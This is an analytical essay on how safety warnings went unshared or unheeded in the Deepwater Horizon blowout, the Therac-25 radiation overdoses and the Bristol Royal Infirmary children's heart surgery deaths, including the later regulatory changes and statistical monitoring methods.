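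BP had plenty of reasons to check Halliburton's work. One of BP's own cementing experts had warned in March that foam would be hard to keep stable in this well. BP's engineers thought Gagliano started tests too late and had already asked Halliburton to replace him. On the day of the blowout, they were still emailing about how to manage him until then. Yet they didn't ask for the missing foam results or have their own expert review the recipe. When the expert saw the recipe after the accident, he immediately raised several concerns. Halliburton says BP was responsible for judging the risk as operator, but BP had hired Halliburton for its expertise. Boeing similarly accepted a software fix from Collins without running the check that would have exposed the fault.

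Some of this looks like normalization of deviance, because BP saw poor reports and a failed cement job and carried on as before. In 2007 a consultant told BP that Halliburton's laboratory reports on another Gulf project were "difficult to evaluate; often incomplete", and the commission found no sign that BP pressed for better ones. When the cement performed badly on an earlier section of casing at Macondo, Halliburton blamed contamination and BP didn't question the recipe. The term doesn't fit the foam results, because there is no evidence that anyone examined them and judged them acceptable.

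After the accident, liability became a barrier to sharing information. Halliburton refused to give its additives to the laboratory that BP had hired to test the cement, and took eight months to tell the commission when its own last test had finished. In 2013 it pleaded guilty to destroying computer simulations that it had run after the blowout. These actions made the cause of the accident harder to find.

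### The North Sea near miss

On 23 December 2009 a Transocean crew in the North Sea was pumping seawater into a well, which had just passed a negative pressure test, to replace the mud. The crew was moving fluid in a way that made it hard to track how much was coming back, and they attributed signs of an inflow to other work on the rig. Then a valve failed, though it had also passed a test. Oil and gas came up onto the drill floor and spilled into the sea, and the crew narrowly avoided a blowout.

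Macondo differed from the North Sea case in that its faulty barrier was cement and the well was at an earlier stage. But the North Sea investigation found that the successful test had "blinkered" the crew, and the Deepwater Horizon crew later made much the same mistake after wrongly concluding that their well had passed.

Transocean held two conference calls about the incident and sent an advisory, but only to its North Sea staff. It also put a shorter notice on an electronic system open to the whole fleet, but didn't tell crews it was there, so nobody was likely to read it. The National Commission found no evidence that anyone connected with the Deepwater Horizon had heard of the incident. The barrier was Transocean's regional reporting line, not contracts or competition between companies, since both crews worked for Transocean.

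### The inflow of 8 March

An earlier incident at Macondo makes it less certain that the notice would have saved the rig if the crew had read it.

On 8 March 2010, fluid flowed into the well for about 30 minutes before the crew recognized it as a kick. Dewey Revette, the driller, and three others on duty that day were also on duty for the blowout on 20 April. In March they stopped the pumps, checked for flow and closed the well, which they failed to do in April. But the drill pipe had become stuck, and BP had to cut it and drill around it.

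Ten days after the slow response, BP sent a "lessons learned" document to its drilling staff in the Gulf. It told them to discuss any change in the readings, "no matter how subtle", and not to be afraid of false alarms. John Guide, BP's team leader, told the company's supervisors on the rig to "up their game" and spoke to the contractors about closer monitoring. Nobody hid the lesson from the contractors, but they may have received less detail because the written document went to BP's own staff.

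Guide later admitted that the extra attention had lasted only until the pressure test. The National Commission suggests this was because BP had focused on monitoring the well during drilling, which was over by 20 April. The crew had heard the warning but apparently did not think it applied any more.

Communication between the companies on the rig was also poor. On the morning of 20 April, a mudlogger, one of the contractors who monitored the well, warned a Transocean assistant driller that pumping mud to a supply boat would make an inflow harder to spot. The assistant driller said he would deal with it but never got back to her. Joseph Keith, the mudlogger on duty that evening, later said he had had similar worries about the simultaneous work but had not told anyone.

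Engineers on shore could have provided another check. BP paid for a live feed of the rig's data and had a room in Houston with screens to show it, but used the room mostly for meetings. In a presentation on 14 April, BP's staff noted that early warnings were usually present but "invisible in the mountain of data". The company was developing a system to analyse such data as it came in, and planned the first trial for late 2010. On the night of the blowout, BP had no second opinion on the readings to withhold or ignore, because it had never assigned anyone to produce one.

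### A permit for a deeper plug

MMS rules required the top of the final cement plug to be no more than 1,000 feet below the seafloor. BP wanted to put it 3,300 feet down. On 16 April it applied for permission to depart from the rule, and MMS approved the procedure the same day.

To judge the plan, MMS needed to know how far the pressure in the well would fall when the crew removed the mud, and how good the cement at the bottom was. The barrier to sharing this information was that MMS had no duty to ask for it. The National Commission found that MMS regulations did not address many of the main risk factors behind the blowout.

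An alert MMS official could still have asked BP about the change, but might not have learned much, because BP had made no formal risk analysis of it. BP's engineers also revised the procedure again before the crew began work on 20 April, so the plan MMS approved was not quite the one the crew carried out.

### Seven years without a lost-time injury

Executives from BP and Transocean visited the rig on the day of the explosion, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. Their tour reached the drill floor during the pressure test.

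The safety record was real, but it measured injuries, which are a poor guide to the risk of a blowout. Falls and crushed fingers are common enough to count, and a company can reduce them with guardrails, gloves and supervision. Blowouts are rare, and preventing them depends on things like cement, mud weight and whether anyone understands a pressure reading. Engineers call protection against the first kind of accident personal safety and protection against the second process safety. Misreading a pressure test injures nobody at the time, so a rig's injury rate can stay at zero while its control of the well gets worse.

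Both companies knew that a blowout was one of the worst things that could happen. In a 2009 assessment, BP listed loss of well control first among its major accident risks in drilling, and estimated that it could kill ten or more people and cost $1 billion to $5 billion. BP had also received a clear warning about relying on injury rates. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, an independent panel found that BP had used those rates to judge process safety.

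The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP's policies still emphasized production, personal safety and "lagging" indicators, which count harm after it has happened. Employees' performance plans contained no measures of process safety. Transocean had recognized that it needed such measures, but its bonuses gave them too little weight. In 2011 Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, although nine of its employees had died on the Deepwater Horizon.

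The board also considered other things companies could measure, including kicks. If a company had tracked how long its crews took to notice a kick, this rig would have had a bad result six weeks before the blowout. That result might have made the executives' visit less celebratory, but managers would still have had to act on it, and BP did try to act on the March incident.

### Offshore regulation since 2010

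Before the blowout, MMS leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and enforced the safety rules. In 2010 and 2011 the Interior Department split MMS up. One office took over revenue collection, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) handled leasing and environmental reviews, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) handled safety.

BSEE issued its main new rule on blowouts in 2016. According to the Interior Department, it covered blowout preventers, outside reviews of equipment, real-time monitoring, safe drilling margins and centralizers, several of which had been problems at Macondo. The department revised the rule three years later. Its *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019) describes the change as removing unnecessary burdens. In 2023, under another president, the department tightened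 the rule again, saying the 2019 version had "weakened certain safety provisions."

Exceptions to a rule may matter as much as its text. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* cites reporting that BSEE had granted 1,700 waivers by the time it published the 2019 revision. Many of them may have been harmless, but BP's deep plug was also an authorized exception.

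In February 2026 BSEE proposed loosening the 2023 rule. Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026), operators would make three changes:

- They would stop sending reports of blowout preventer failures to BSEE if it had chosen a third party to collect them.
- They would have 120 days to start investigating a failure, up from 90.
- They would show BSEE the qualifications of their independent reviewers only if it asked.

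BSEE says it would still have access to the failure data and that safety would not suffer. The changes are small, but BSEE estimates they would save the whole industry only about $434,000 over ten years, or roughly $43,000 a year. Savings that small seem a poor reason to make the regulator ask for information it now receives automatically, given what MMS failed to ask in 2010.

The department has also proposed changes to the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic waters off Alaska. It argues that the changes would reduce unnecessary regulation (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*).

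On 10 July 2026 the Interior Department merged BOEM and BSEE back into one agency, the Marine Minerals Administration. *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the department's order, leaves revenue collection with a separate office and keeps all existing regulations in force, including the 2023 rule. The department argues that the split had duplicated management and made coordination harder, and that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operations rather than how MMS was organized.

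Democrats and environmental groups say the merger reverses an important reform (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* objects that one agency will again handle both leasing and safety, an arrangement it says an independent commission found to create dangerous conflicts of interest. The concern is reasonable, since the new agency's acting director also runs BOEM, the leasing bureau, according to Mondaq's *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration*.

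One argument for the merger is that it could reduce structural secrecy, since two agencies can fail to share information just as two companies can. But neither splitting nor merging the agencies determines what an operator has to tell the regulator, and that was the weakness in BP's permit. The new agency's director has until July 2027 to report on its safety and inspection program.

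## Therac-25: six radiation overdoses and the explanations that delayed a fix

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and three of them died from the effects. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, had installed only 11 of the machines.

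The Therac-25's manufacturer heard from the hospital after every accident, whereas at Macondo several companies each held part of the evidence. Even so, the manufacturer found the first software fault only after the fifth overdose and the second only after the sixth.

The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). Nobody had officially investigated the accidents, so Leveson and Turner worked from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They could not get AECL's software development records. Their account therefore has much stronger evidence of what AECL told hospitals than of what its engineers privately believed.

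### Two kinds of beam

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons spread out by magnets. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays. A cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays but absorbed so many of them that this mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode.

A rotating turntable put the right equipment in the beam's path:

| Turntable position | Equipment in the path | Beam |
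|---|---|---|
| Electron | Scanning magnets and a dose meter | Weak, at 5 to 25 million electron volts |
| X-ray | Target, filter and a dose meter | About 100 times the current, at 25 million electron volts |
| Field light | A mirror, for lining up the patient with ordinary light | None |

If the machine fired the X-ray beam with the turntable in either of the other positions, the target and filter were missing and a concentrated electron beam hit the patient. A beam that intense saturated the dose meters and made them read low, so the operator's screen could show an underdose when the patient had received about 100 times the prescribed amount.

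AECL's earlier Therac-20, developed with the French company CGR, also had both modes. It was based on an older machine that could run without a computer, and it kept that machine's interlocks, which physically prevent operation in a dangerous state. Independent circuits monitored the electron beam's scanning, and mechanical interlocks provided further protection. On the Therac-25, AECL left out many of these devices and relied on software to position the turntable and check it. A single programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the program for the Therac-6, an X-ray-only machine. AECL also reused some Therac-20 routines.

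AECL analysed the machine's safety in March 1983. It considered only hardware faults in the computer and left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion and gave no justification. The analysis therefore barely covered the software, which now handled most of the machine's safety functions.

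### Marietta, Hamilton and Yakima

On 3 June 1985 a 61-year-old woman was having electron treatment near her collarbone at the Kennestone centre in Marietta, Georgia. She felt "this red-hot sensation" and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. The patient lost her breast and the use of her arm.

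Still says he asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. The patient sued in November 1985. AECL later said that nobody had reported the incident to it before it received the lawsuit in March 1986, although it remembered "some rather odd questions" from Still. AECL did not investigate or change anything.

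The second accident happened seven weeks later in Hamilton, Ontario. The machine stopped after five seconds, showing an "H-tilt" error and "no dose". The operator pressed the "P" key, for "proceed", four times, with the same result each time. The machine then locked, and a technician found nothing wrong with it. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer in November. Had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the overdose.

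This time AECL did investigate. It could not reproduce the failure, but suspected one of the three small switches that signaled the turntable's position to the computer. Its engineers found that one broken connection could make the position ambiguous. They changed the design to tolerate a single switch failure and added a software check on the turntable's movement. These were improvements, but AECL had no proof that a switch had caused the overdose, and it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident".

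AECL nevertheless told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. Leveson and Turner suspect that this figure came from the failure rate of a switch, typically about one in 100,000. If an accident now required two independent failures instead of one, the risk from switches would fall by about that factor, but the risk from a programming error would not change.

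A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a potentiometer, which would measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau asked for this too, and wanted dose-rate errors to stop treatment completely so that operators could not resume it by pressing "P". AECL did not install the potentiometer, but it reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three.

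In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped red marks on her hip. The hospital's staff considered the trays that shaped the beam, her chemotherapy and her heating pad as possible causes, and X-rayed the pad to compare its wires with the stripes. They also wrote to AECL, which replied on 24 February 1986 that the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25". It gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. By then AECL knew about the Hamilton accident, and some of its managers must have known about the Georgia lawsuit.

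The hospital recorded the cause of the third accident as unknown. Its physicist later explained that the staff had not suspected an overdose because AECL had promised a 100,000-fold improvement. AECL had based that promise on a guess about what caused the second accident.

### Tyler and the missed edit

On 21 March 1986 an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, returned to the bottom of the screen and turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested, and she pressed "P" to proceed.

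The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second burst hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months after the overdose, which later simulations suggested was 16,500 to 25,000 rads.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the error. One reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, says AECL also told him it knew of no other overdoses. The engineers suggested an electrical fault instead, but an independent firm found none. The hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, "Malfunction 54" appeared again, and a second patient received a fatal dose.

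Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the error depended on speed. Even then AECL could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the operator had to make the correction quickly. Leveson and Turner reconstruct the fault from AECL's own description:

1. The operator entered "x" and moved to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The program recorded that data entry was complete.
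2. The data-entry routine loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began setting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. A timing routine ran several times during this wait and was supposed to check for edits. It did so only while a flag showed that the magnets were being set, but it cleared that flag at the end of its first run. After that, it missed any edit.
4. Within the eight seconds, the operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line. The screen now showed electron mode. A separate routine read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
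5. The data-entry routine finished, found data entry still marked as complete and moved on without reloading the beam settings.

The machine was now set to fire an X-ray-strength beam through a turntable positioned for electrons, and the software apparently had no check for the mismatch. Programmers call this kind of bug a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which routines running at the same time finish. A slow typist would never have triggered it, so it appeared with an experienced operator and not in AECL's tests.

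AECL changed the code so that the flag stayed on until all the magnets were set, and added a check that the cursor was still on the command line. Until it could install the repair, it wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the "up" key and tape the switch underneath so that nobody could edit a prescription. The letter did not mention a defect or an overdose. On 2 May the FDA declared the machine defective and ordered AECL to write to hospitals again and submit a plan to fix the machine.

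AECL's quality manager testified that staff had already found a "cursor up" problem in the machine's service mode twice in 1985, including at Kennestone, and that AECL thought it had fixed the problem both times. Nobody can now establish whether this was related to the Tyler fault.

### The counter that returned to zero

The FDA and AECL then spent months arguing over the plan. In July 1986 the FDA asked for a documented test plan. AECL replied in September that no single plan existed, because it had tested and used the hardware and software together "over many years". It supplied one in November, but the FDA wanted further changes. Hospitals were still using the machines when the sixth accident happened.

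On 17 January 1987 an operator in Yakima put the turntable in the field-light position to line up a patient, then gave the "set" command that should have moved it back for treatment. The beam came on with the mirror still in its path. The screen showed no dose, and the machine paused. The operator pressed "P", and the beam came on again. The patient probably received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He already had terminal cancer and died in April of complications from the overdose.

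After a week of checking the hardware, AECL looked at the software and found a different fault. During setup, the program repeatedly ran a test routine while it waited for the machine to be ready. Another routine checked the turntable only if a variable called Class3 was not zero. The programmer had the test routine add one to Class3 on every pass, when setting the variable to a fixed nonzero number would have been enough.

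The variable Class3 occupied one byte, so it could not go higher than 255. On every 256th pass through the test routine, it returned to zero and the program skipped the turntable check. The routine ran several hundred times during a normal setup, so this happened regularly. It became dangerous when an operator gave the "set" command at exactly that moment, with the turntable still in the field-light position. AECL repaired the fault by giving Class3 a fixed nonzero value.

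An FDA official thought this fault had probably also caused the Hamilton accident. If so, the switch repair had left the real cause in place for a year and a half. The only evidence is the similarity between the two accidents, and nobody has established which faults caused the overdoses at Hamilton and Kennestone or the first one at Yakima.

AECL's quality manager reportedly said that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the sixth accident. At least one of them, a circuit designed to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, is unlikely to have done so, because it took its signal from the dose meters and the field-light position had no dose meter. The FDA called the plan insufficient, required a hardware interlock on the turntable and, in February 1987, had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment.

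That advice lasted until August. The final plan included the turntable interlock, the single-pulse circuit, clearer error messages and the potentiometer that the Hamilton consultant had recommended in September 1985. The potentiometer would probably have prevented the last accident, but it might not have prevented the two in Tyler, where the turntable was in the position shown on the screen and the beam settings were wrong.

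### Blown fuses on the Therac-20

The Therac-20 contained the same data-entry fault, but nobody noticed until after the Tyler accidents. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, then tried to reproduce the fault on his own Therac-20 and at first could not. But he had noticed that whenever a new class of students started using the machine, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and that the trouble then disappeared for months. Students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger experimented and found that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses.

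The independent circuits on the Therac-20 had kept the beam from turning on, so the fault had blown some fuses but injured nobody. Because the hardware kept software errors from hurting anyone, an engineer who saw only the injury record would have concluded that the code was safe to reuse. AECL removed that hardware in the Therac-25 and kept the code. Its quality manager apparently did not know that the new machine contained Therac-20 routines.

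People at the centre had seen the fuses blow for as long as it had owned the machine, and they seem to have treated this as a nuisance. That was understandable in Chicago, where the interlocks worked. To learn anything from the blown fuses, AECL would have needed to hear about them, trace the cause to the software and remember where else it had used the code.

### Clearing the message

The Therac-25 stopped so often that its operators got used to the interruptions. One therapist reported about 40 dose-rate errors on some days. Many error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers. At Tyler, a sheet on the machine described malfunction 54 as "dose input 2". An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low.

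The machine required a complete reset after serious errors, but it only paused after others, including many dose errors, and the operator could continue by pressing "P". An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to the malfunctions and that her training had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose seemed virtually impossible.

The operators' response to error messages is a fairly simple form of normalization of deviance. After hundreds of harmless messages, they came to treat each one as a prompt to press a key rather than a sign that something was wrong. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's engineers could measure a burned O-ring and argue about the margin, but the Therac-25 operators had nothing to examine. Pressing "P" was also the standard procedure. AECL had in effect made the judgement for them when it classed a possible overdose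 as a minor fault.

Stopping treatment after every dose error would have prevented the later bursts in these accidents, but not the first. The later bursts followed one extra key press in the first Tyler accident and the last Yakima accident, and several at Hamilton. At Yakima, stopping would have roughly halved the dose, although AECL estimated that even a single burst delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads.

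### Safe use as proof

AECL repeatedly used the machine's past record as evidence that it could not have caused an injury. It told Yakima there had been no similar cases, reportedly told Tyler the same, and cited years of use to the FDA instead of providing a test plan. Even in the safety analysis it prepared after all six accidents, AECL assumed a single failure rate for every kind of software error and justified the number by the software's past performance.

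AECL, like NASA, treated past success as evidence of safety. But NASA knew about the damaged O-rings and decided that the damage was acceptable, while AECL mostly denied that there was any damage to explain. Each unexplained injury stayed out of the record, and AECL then used the clean record as a reason to dismiss the next one. Vaughan's term fits the operators better than the company, because AECL never decided that some overdosing was tolerable.

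Concealment explains some of the company's behaviour. AECL's August 1985 letter to American hospitals about Hamilton did not mention that a patient had been hurt, and if Hager's account is right, its staff told him something false. When users complained in 1986 about the lack of information, an AECL representative said the company did not want to "spread rumors". But FDA investigators found that AECL had no system for following up accident reports, so the people answering one hospital may not have known what another had reported. At the time, American law required manufacturers to report serious injuries to the FDA but did not require hospitals to report them to anyone. Each hospital knew of one strange burn and depended mainly on AECL to learn about the others.

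### Reliability and safety

Leveson (1995), in *Medical Devices*, argues that AECL confused reliability with safety. Software is reliable if it rarely fails to do what its designers intended, while a system is safe if it does not cause harm, even when a part fails. Leveson calls the Therac-25 software highly reliable because it worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone.

That description is a little generous for a machine that could stop 40 times in a day and whose users also complained of doses 10 to 30 percent too low. But the distinction is sound, and the two Therac machines illustrate it. The same error blew a fuse on one and killed patients on the other, so nobody could have determined from the code alone whether it was safe. Software can also be dangerous when it works as designed, as Boeing's MCAS did on both accident flights.

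The practical lesson is to assume that the software contains another error and to make sure that no single error can kill someone. Some users had already reached this conclusion. The clinic in Vancouver added its own interlock to its Therac-25 as a backup, although AECL called the interlock redundant.

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found little improvement after three decades. The Therac-25 had too little memory for a proper audit trail, which is a record of what a machine did. Audit trails had since become common, but companies now collected so much data that they often noticed a problem only after an accident. Leveson had admired the FDA's first response to the Therac-25, but she criticized the agency for weak follow-through and for concentrating more on reporting accidents than on preventing them.

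In her view, other habits had changed little. Engineers still replaced hardware interlocks with software, assumed that reused code was safe because it had run for a long time, and blamed operators for mistakes caused by confusing designs. Safety standards still focused on whether software met its requirements, although most software accidents came from wrong requirements. The Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors.

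Leveson is especially critical of numerical risk assessments. She writes that in every software accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, somebody had used one to argue that the accident could not happen. Her evidence comes only from accidents, so we cannot tell from it how often similar assessments were right, or whether engineers would have made better decisions without them. Her narrower objection, that an assessment cannot show a software-controlled machine is safe if it leaves out the software, is much stronger. AECL left out the software in its 1983 assessment, and did so again two years later when it calculated a figure for the switch repair.

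## Bristol Royal Infirmary: high death rates in children's heart surgery

In five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994, babies who had open-heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, a hospital in the west of England, died at roughly twice the rate of those who had it elsewhere. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, became worried soon after he arrived in 1988, but the hospital did not stop the riskiest operations until 1995.

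The anomaly at Bristol was a high death rate, which people could see only by comparing several years of figures with those of other hospitals. A radiation burn from the Therac-25 was plainly an anomaly, but a single death at Bristol was not, because some babies with serious heart defects die even in the best units.

The main account is *Learning from Bristol* (2001), the report of the Bristol public inquiry, which took evidence from 577 witnesses. Their memories of important conversations often conflict, and some of those conflicts remain unresolved.

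### A small unit on two sites

In open-heart surgery, the surgeon stops the heart while a machine keeps blood flowing to the other organs. In 1984 the government made Bristol one of a few specialist centres for heart surgery on babies. The unit was very small. According to the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Chronology of Key Events Relevant to and Including Expression of Concerns*, it performed three operations on children under one in its first year and 14 in the next.

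The two surgeons, James Wisheart and Janardan Dhasmana, also operated on adults, and the children recovered in a unit shared with adults. The children's heart specialists worked at another hospital, several hundred yards away up a steep hill, so they could take little part in surgery or intensive care.

Outsiders criticized the results early on. In 1986 Andrew Henderson, a Welsh professor, wrote that people regarded Bristol as "at the bottom of the UK league for quality". After a critical BBC programme in 1987, the surgeons and heart specialists complained of "a campaign of vilification" and claimed that their results were at least as good as those of other units. One of them, Hyam Joffe, later told the inquiry that this was "a partial overstatement".

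### Bolsin's letter and his data

Bolsin had worked at the Brompton Hospital in London, and he thought the operations at Bristol took too long. In 1989 he told Cedric Prys-Roberts, the professor of anaesthesia, who advised him to keep a record.

On 7 August 1990 Bolsin wrote to John Roylance, who managed the hospital. He wrote mostly about misleading statements in the hospital's application to become a self-governing trust, but added that the death rate for open-heart surgery on babies was "one of the highest in the country, and the problem should be addressed". The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *The Expression of Concerns by Individuals and Reaction to Those Concerns* records that Roylance telephoned Bolsin about the trust application, and later said that he had not read the letter as a call to investigate the surgery. Bolsin said that Wisheart rebuked him at a meeting for taking the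 matter to "outsiders", but Wisheart denied that the meeting took place. Brian Williams, who chaired the anaesthetists' division, remembered Wisheart being annoyed by the letter, which gives Bolsin's account some support.

Bolsin and a colleague, Andrew Black, then compiled the results for 233 children who had open-heart surgery in 1991 and 1992. They did not tell the surgeons, because Bolsin feared losing access to the records. They found high death rates for several operations. One of their figures, for repairing a hole between the heart's lower chambers, was wrong, and Bolsin eventually apologized to Roylance for it. The mistake was a good reason to check the data, but it did not justify ignoring them. A statistician who checked the pair's tests for the inquiry thought the calculations were correct, and the tests showed Bristol doing significantly worse on several operations.

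Bolsin took his concerns or his figures to many people:

| Date | Person | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1993 | John Farndon, professor of surgery | Advised him to check the data and share them with the surgeons |
| October 1993 | Christopher Monk, head of anaesthesia | Did not show the surgeons the data, because nobody had verified them, but says he told both of his concerns |
| November 1993 | John Vann Jones, head of cardiac services | Questioned the faulty figure and expected Bolsin to come back; accepted in April 1994 that there was a problem |
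| December 1993 | Jane Ashwell, Department of Health | Spoke and wrote to Farndon |
| April 1994 | Janet Maher, manager for surgery | Advised him to talk to Monk and the surgeons |
| July 1994 | Peter Doyle, Department of Health | Filed the data without reading them and asked the professor of cardiac surgery for reassurance |

Most of these people referred the problem to somebody else, often back to the surgeons. Bolsin also missed chances to press his concerns. In February 1994 he told Ashwell that he saw little benefit in a further investigation at that stage, provided the hospital kept its promises to improve. That April, Monk arranged a dinner so that Bolsin and Gianni Angelini, the professor of cardiac surgery, could raise their concerns with Wisheart. Monk asked whether they had any concerns, and neither man answered. Three days later Wisheart told the hospital's board that the unit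 was getting excellent results with children.

Wisheart said he did not learn until February 1995 that Bolsin had collected data. But in November 1993 he took his own figures to Vann Jones because he had heard that Bolsin had visited Vann Jones a day or two earlier. Wisheart may have known only that the two had talked, but it seems odd that he did not ask what Bolsin had brought.

### The operation of January 1995

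Some babies are born with the heart's two main arteries the wrong way round, and surgeons can correct this with an "arterial switch". Dhasmana halted his switch operations on newborns in September 1992 after five babies had died. He went to Birmingham twice to learn from a surgeon there, and gave up the operation on newborns in 1993. He continued to perform it on older children.

In January 1995 Dhasmana was due to operate on 18-month-old Joshua Loveday. Angelini urged Wisheart to stop the operation, first in person and then in writing. The evening before the operation, nine doctors met and decided to consider only clinical factors. They agreed there was no clinical reason to cancel, because Dhasmana's results with older children were acceptable and the case was urgent. Only Bolsin dissented, on other grounds. Wisheart knew that Roylance was considering an independent review of the unit,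 but did not tell the meeting because he thought doing so might put more pressure on Dhasmana.

Joshua died on 12 January. Doyle then advised the hospital against any more heart surgery on babies, and two outside specialists reviewed the unit in February. The hospital agreed to send urgent complex cases elsewhere and to leave the rest for a new surgeon, who arrived in May. Wisheart stopped operating on children, except existing patients whose parents asked for him.

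### How a high death rate can look like bad luck

Bristol had seven deaths in 25 operations in 1987, but that year's figures proved very little. If each operation carries a 20 percent risk of death, a unit that performs 25 a year will average five deaths, and by luck alone it will have seven or more in about 22 percent of years.

Even a much worse unit can escape notice. Suppose an investigator steps in only when a unit has ten deaths in a year, which would happen to the average unit less than 2 percent of the time. A unit with twice the average risk would stay below ten in about four years out of ten, and a unit with one and a half times the average risk would do so in about eight years out of ten.

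A cumulative chart includes the earlier years by plotting the running total of observed deaths minus the deaths expected at an average unit. The table gives this total for open-heart surgery on children under one at Bristol. The numbers of operations and deaths come from the inquiry's chronology. The expected deaths are calculated from the yearly ratios between death rates at Bristol and in the rest of England in the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Statistics Relating to the Clinical Performance of Paediatric Cardiac Surgical Services*.

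| Year | Operations | Deaths | Expected deaths | Running difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 24 | 6 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| 1987 | 25 | 7 | 5.6 | +2.4 |
| 1988 | 29 | 11 | 5.4 | +8.0 |
| 1989 | 40 | 15 | 7.8 | +15.2 |
| 1990 | 39 | 5 | 6.3 | +13.9 |
| 1991 | 46 | 14 | 6.8 | +21.1 |

By the end of 1989 the unit had had 39 deaths, when about 24 would have been typical. An average unit would have less than one chance in a thousand of having that many deaths or more.

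In 1990 Bristol's death rate was below the national rate, and the inquiry's statisticians accepted that this might have reassured people that any problem was over. But on the cumulative chart, that year would have reduced the excess of 15 deaths by only about one.

National figures took about 18 months to reach hospitals, so Bristol's doctors could not have compared their 1988 results with them until 1990. Both the chart and a simple test on that single year would have raised the alarm then. The chart's advantage is that one good year would not have cancelled the alarm.

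Someone who keeps checking a chart will eventually see a false alarm. *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter* (2024) recommends sequential tests, which account for repeated checking. These tests use a running score that rises with each death and falls with each survival, by amounts that depend on the patient's expected risk. A score that reaches a preset limit triggers an alert. By a rough calculation from the table, a test designed to detect a doubling in the odds of death, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, would have reached its limit on the 1989 figures.

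Factories had long used cumulative charts to monitor quality (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000, *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*).

### What the inquiry's statisticians found

David Spiegelhalter led the inquiry's statistical team, which used two national sources, neither very good. Hospital Episode Statistics were administrative records coded by clerks without medical training. The UK Cardiac Surgical Register held figures that surgeons sent in and nobody checked. The team also used local records, including the surgeons' logs and the children's case notes.

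The team compared Bristol with the other specialist centres in England, grouping patients by age, type of operation and period. It then estimated Bristol's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected for comparable patients. The estimate is statistical, so it cannot identify which children would have survived at another centre.

Hospital records gave an estimate of 24.1 excess deaths among the 41 children under one who died after open-heart surgery between 1991 and March 1995, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 12 to 34. The inquiry's better-known figure is 30 to 35 excess deaths. Its summary applies this figure to children under one, but in the statisticians' detailed results it covers open-heart operations on children of all ages.

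Bristol's death rate for these babies stayed at around 25 to 30 percent, while the rate elsewhere fell from 21 percent in 1984–87 to 12 percent in 1991–95. Bristol had failed to improve as other hospitals did, though it had not necessarily got worse.

Separately, medical experts reviewed the case notes of 80 children. They judged that about 30 percent of children had received less than adequate care, and that different treatment could reasonably have changed the outcome in just over 5 percent. They criticized many stages of care and did not single out the surgery. Nobody did the same review at another hospital, so the findings can't show whether Bristol was unusual.

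### The surgeons' objections

Wisheart argued that the national data were unreliable and that other hospitals might have under-reported deaths. He pointed out that the two sources differed widely, with one analysis of children under one showing 27.2 excess deaths in the hospital records and only 12.9 in the surgical register. The difference is a good reason to distrust any exact figure, but a weaker reason to doubt that Bristol had a problem, since both sources showed an excess. The statisticians checked the hospital records against death registrations and found that the records included over 95 percent of deaths within 30 days of open surgery.

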